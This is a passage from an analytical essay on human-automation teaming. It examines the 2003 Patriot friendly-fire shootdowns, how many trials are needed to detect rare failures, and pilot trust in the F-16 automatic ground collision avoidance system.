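According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army analysis, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may cover different intervals, and the inquiry had the most direct evidence.

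The crew fired because they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, but waiting would have been a poor choice against a real missile. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense". The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) adds that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war. Every anti-radiation missile symbol on a Patriot screen was therefore a false alarm, but the crew could not have known that.

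### A precaution that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile near Karbala. The command centre saw it too, and so did a second battery, which calculated that the missile would hit its own position. The official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), found that the matching reports had made all three "increasingly confident". The officer in charge at the centre ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. The battery fired at once, and two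 missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This was a mode error, like that of a pilot who thinks the autopilot is still flying. The precaution added a human decision, but the person making it did not realise it was the decision to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that soldiers had violated the procedures for making launchers ready, which suggests that the procedures might have worked if followed.

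According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a CBS 11 investigation based partly on unnamed army sources, the operators could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone did. The screen then showed the target as destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

### What the tests and training had left out

Some of the causes had already appeared in tests. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot's software misclassified objects. Developers assumed that crews would make up for these errors, but nobody tested whether they could. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted in a briefing that too few aircraft had been identified electronically during exercises in the region. Philip Coyle, a former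 head of the Pentagon's testing office, said tests had exposed related communication problems in the early 1990s.

Patriot's software and crew training suited a heavy missile attack, but the main task in Iraq was to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries in 30 days of war, against nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Batteries were also scattered and often had poor links to other units' radar.

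Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their other skills had faded. The army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" that replaced judgement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising general types of threat, but not false alarms.

Simulators could have supplied some of the missing practice if their operators had been able to reproduce false missile tracks. Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battalion, saw such tracks on its screens in Kuwait before the invasion, but the manufacturer's trainer there could not make the system imitate them. A battery in Jordan had already seen false tracks, but nobody passed the warning on to the units in Kuwait.

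### People or radar?

Hawley blames the way the army combined people with automation. As engineers added automatic functions, operators became supervisors, but their training and selection hardly changed. After its success in 1991, the army became overconfident, cut training and put less experienced people in the control stations. In his view, any automated weapon with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, which makes his explanation more convincing than one constructed afterwards.

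Part of Hawley's case concerns vigilance. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen where nothing happens, and short simulator sessions don't reproduce those long, uneventful watches. But boredom is a poor explanation for the Tornado shootdown. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery had shot down an Iraqi missile the previous day and was tracking up to 50 objects at the time.

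Others place more blame on the technology. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that neighbouring batteries picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that the software matched to real aircraft. He also thinks the interceptors' homing was faulty, because two of them turned a long way to reach the jets. John Pike, a defence analyst, says the army had never trained with so many batteries side by side, and Coyle blames the software.

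Hawley accepts much of this account for the F/A-18. The track was false, probably because of radar interference, and the interceptor found no missile at the predicted location but did find the jet. Nobody can settle the details because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders worked.

Riggs reports two further events that help separate the explanations. About 100 miles to the south, another battery had orders to fire at White's wingman, whose F/A-18 also appeared on the screen as a missile. Its officers had more time, looked at the flight data and held fire. The next day, the display at the battery that had killed White showed 15 missiles at once, and the officers did nothing because they no longer trusted it. The technical fault was present in both cases, and the officers' response to it decided the outcome. This supports Hawley, although a crew that ignores 15 symbols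 might also ignore a real missile.

Extra time doesn't always help, either. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets over the Red Sea and shot one down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the responsible officer went almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement without ordering a cease-fire.

After 2003, the army added checks before launch and included incidents like those in Iraq in its training. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software that Hawley took part in, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft for reasons similar to those in Iraq. As of 2017, this still happened when tests departed from the script. These results suggest that a test can reproduce the failure if it includes surprises. But Hawley also saw testers simplify events because the crews were not ready for them, and the request to release the 2006 software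 mostly left out the human problems.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Most experiments on human-autonomy teams are far too small to reveal a failure as rare as these two. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of independent trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is, by convention, the one at which such a lucky run would have a 5% chance:

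(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 41,000 | 0.007% |

The Autonomous Warrior event in 2018 had 13 trials. Even if the IMPACT station had made no dangerous mistakes in any of them, its true rate of such mistakes could still have been as high as one in five missions. The same formula gives the 13% cited earlier for the X-62A's 21 flights.

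Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. At that rate, a trial with 100 friendly flights would have had a 0.5% chance of producing at least one shootdown. For a 95% chance, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights. The Defense Science Board similarly notes that with so many aircraft and batteries, batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could occur.

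Testers can measure each step that leads to a shootdown rather than wait for the whole accident. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, and several were much more common than a shootdown. If, for example, one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer the query, one in 40 of those flies like a missile, and crews fire at one in ten of the resulting false alarms, then one flight in 20,000 ends in a shootdown. Yet a few hundred trials of each step would show roughly how often it goes wrong. Testers must run these trials under the conditions created by the other steps, because a crew that catches false alarms on a quiet day may not do so with 50 objects on the screen.

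Small samples therefore only partly explain why testing did not prevent the shootdowns. The army had evidence about the first two kinds of failure, but it had not tested the third, the crew's response. Such a test would not have needed many trials.

### An F-16 that pulls itself up

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because of disorientation, distraction or a blackout in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment before a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back. The pilot can override it or switch it off.

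Earlier systems only gave warnings, which can't help an unconscious pilot and are irritating when false. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the way, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because a system that endangered or annoyed pilots would do more harm than good, or pilots would leave it switched off.

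To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, engineers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. These flights gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop minding an automatic recovery and the last moment one can succeed. Time is a better measure than height because the danger at a given height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. At 300 metres, an aircraft diving at 200 metres a second has a second and a half left, while one flying level is in no danger.

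Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust in the collision avoidance system depended most on the absence of false alarms. It also depended on seeing the system work, on a manoeuvre that matched their training, and on two arrowheads in the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. The researchers saw a risk in the arrowheads, because a pilot who knows exactly when the system will intervene could use it to fly lower and harder than before.

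Test pilots know a system unusually well, so researchers next asked whether squadron pilots agreed with them. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, report the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots who had the system in service. According to slides published by the National Academies, the whole research effort, from 2015 to 2018, sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. Joseph Lyons, who worked on both studies, recalled in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots at first disliked the idea of a machine taking full control. Ho and colleagues found that pilots had generally come to trust the system, partly because it had saved lives, but remained somewhat sceptical. They also found that the arrowheads might change how pilots fly, which bears out the earlier worry.

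Few pilots ever need the system, so most of this trust comes from the system not interfering with their flying and from other people's stories. Their favourable opinion may be well founded, but as in the flight experiments on calibrated trust, it doesn't show that they know when the system would fail.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin lists 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. In the first save, soon after the system entered service, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In another save, a student blacked out in a turn and regained consciousness when the aircraft was already recovering.

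These saves are stronger evidence than any answer to a trust questionnaire, because the aircraft would very probably have crashed without the system. They don't establish how often the system fails when a pilot needs it. The laboratory's 98% figure is an estimate of the share of such crashes the system can prevent. Even if the system had worked on 12 out of 12 occasions, the upper limit on its failure rate from the formula would be 22%.

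Evidence about the opposite failure, a harmful recovery, accumulates much faster because every flight tests for it. More than 600 F-16s had the system by about 2019. If each flew 200 times a year, a year without a harmful recovery would mean 120,000 flights without one and put the rate below about one in 40,000. The public accounts give no such count, but they do show that service revealed faults that testing had missed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* mentions that the test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in the field.

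### Why one task carried over more easily

| | Patriot in 2003 | Auto GCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the software must work out | What a distant object is and whose side it is on | Whether its own aircraft can still clear the ground |
| What it depends on | Radar tracks and replies from other aircraft | Its own position and performance, and a terrain map |
| The person's job in the last seconds | Spot a wrong classification and hold fire | None, though the pilot can override |
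| Result of a false alarm | Possibly a destroyed friendly aircraft | An unwanted pull-up |
| How people learn of an error | Later, from someone else | At once, because they feel it |

The first two rows probably matter most. Engineers could test collision avoidance by flying at a hill as often as they liked, and hills are much the same in a test as in a war. Patriot's task depended on the number of friendly aircraft, the state of their transponders and the position of other batteries, and no test had combined these as the war did.

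The third row matters most for human-autonomy teams. Auto GCAS needs nothing from the pilot at the critical moment, so a trial of the aircraft and software covers nearly everything that has to work. Patriot's safety depended on soldiers noticing a rare mistake within a minute, and no comparable trial tested whether they would. With the classification errors of 2003, a Patriot without a crew would have fired at the 15 false missiles as well, so this difference is not a reason to remove people from air defence.

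Patriot's own record is better evidence of causes than a comparison with automatic collision avoidance, because those two systems differ in almost everything. In the same month, with the same equipment and similarly trained crews, Patriot succeeded at one task and failed at another. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Crews had trained for that task for 12 years. The system failed at telling friends from enemies in crowded airspace, which crews had spent much less effort on. How closely the practised task matched the wartime one seems to have mattered more than how automated the system was.

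### One automated system at a time

Auto GCAS makes one kind of decision about one aircraft, and a Patriot crew supervises one battery's software, so neither system is a team of many agents. Nobody assigns tasks, negotiates a plan or redirects a swarm, so their records are little help in judging whether an operator can keep track of a dozen vehicles, or whether agents that work well separately will work well together. Both systems also follow rules that engineers wrote, which means their records can't be used to predict how a learned agent like those in the X-62A would behave after ten years in service.

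In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre agreed about the missile, and each became more confident because of the others' reports. The same radar interference may have affected all three, and, as with the ranked plans in DASH, agreement is weak evidence when errors share a cause. A commander with 100 drones that share the same software and map faces a similar risk, and would have to know where each report came from before treating agreement as confirmation.
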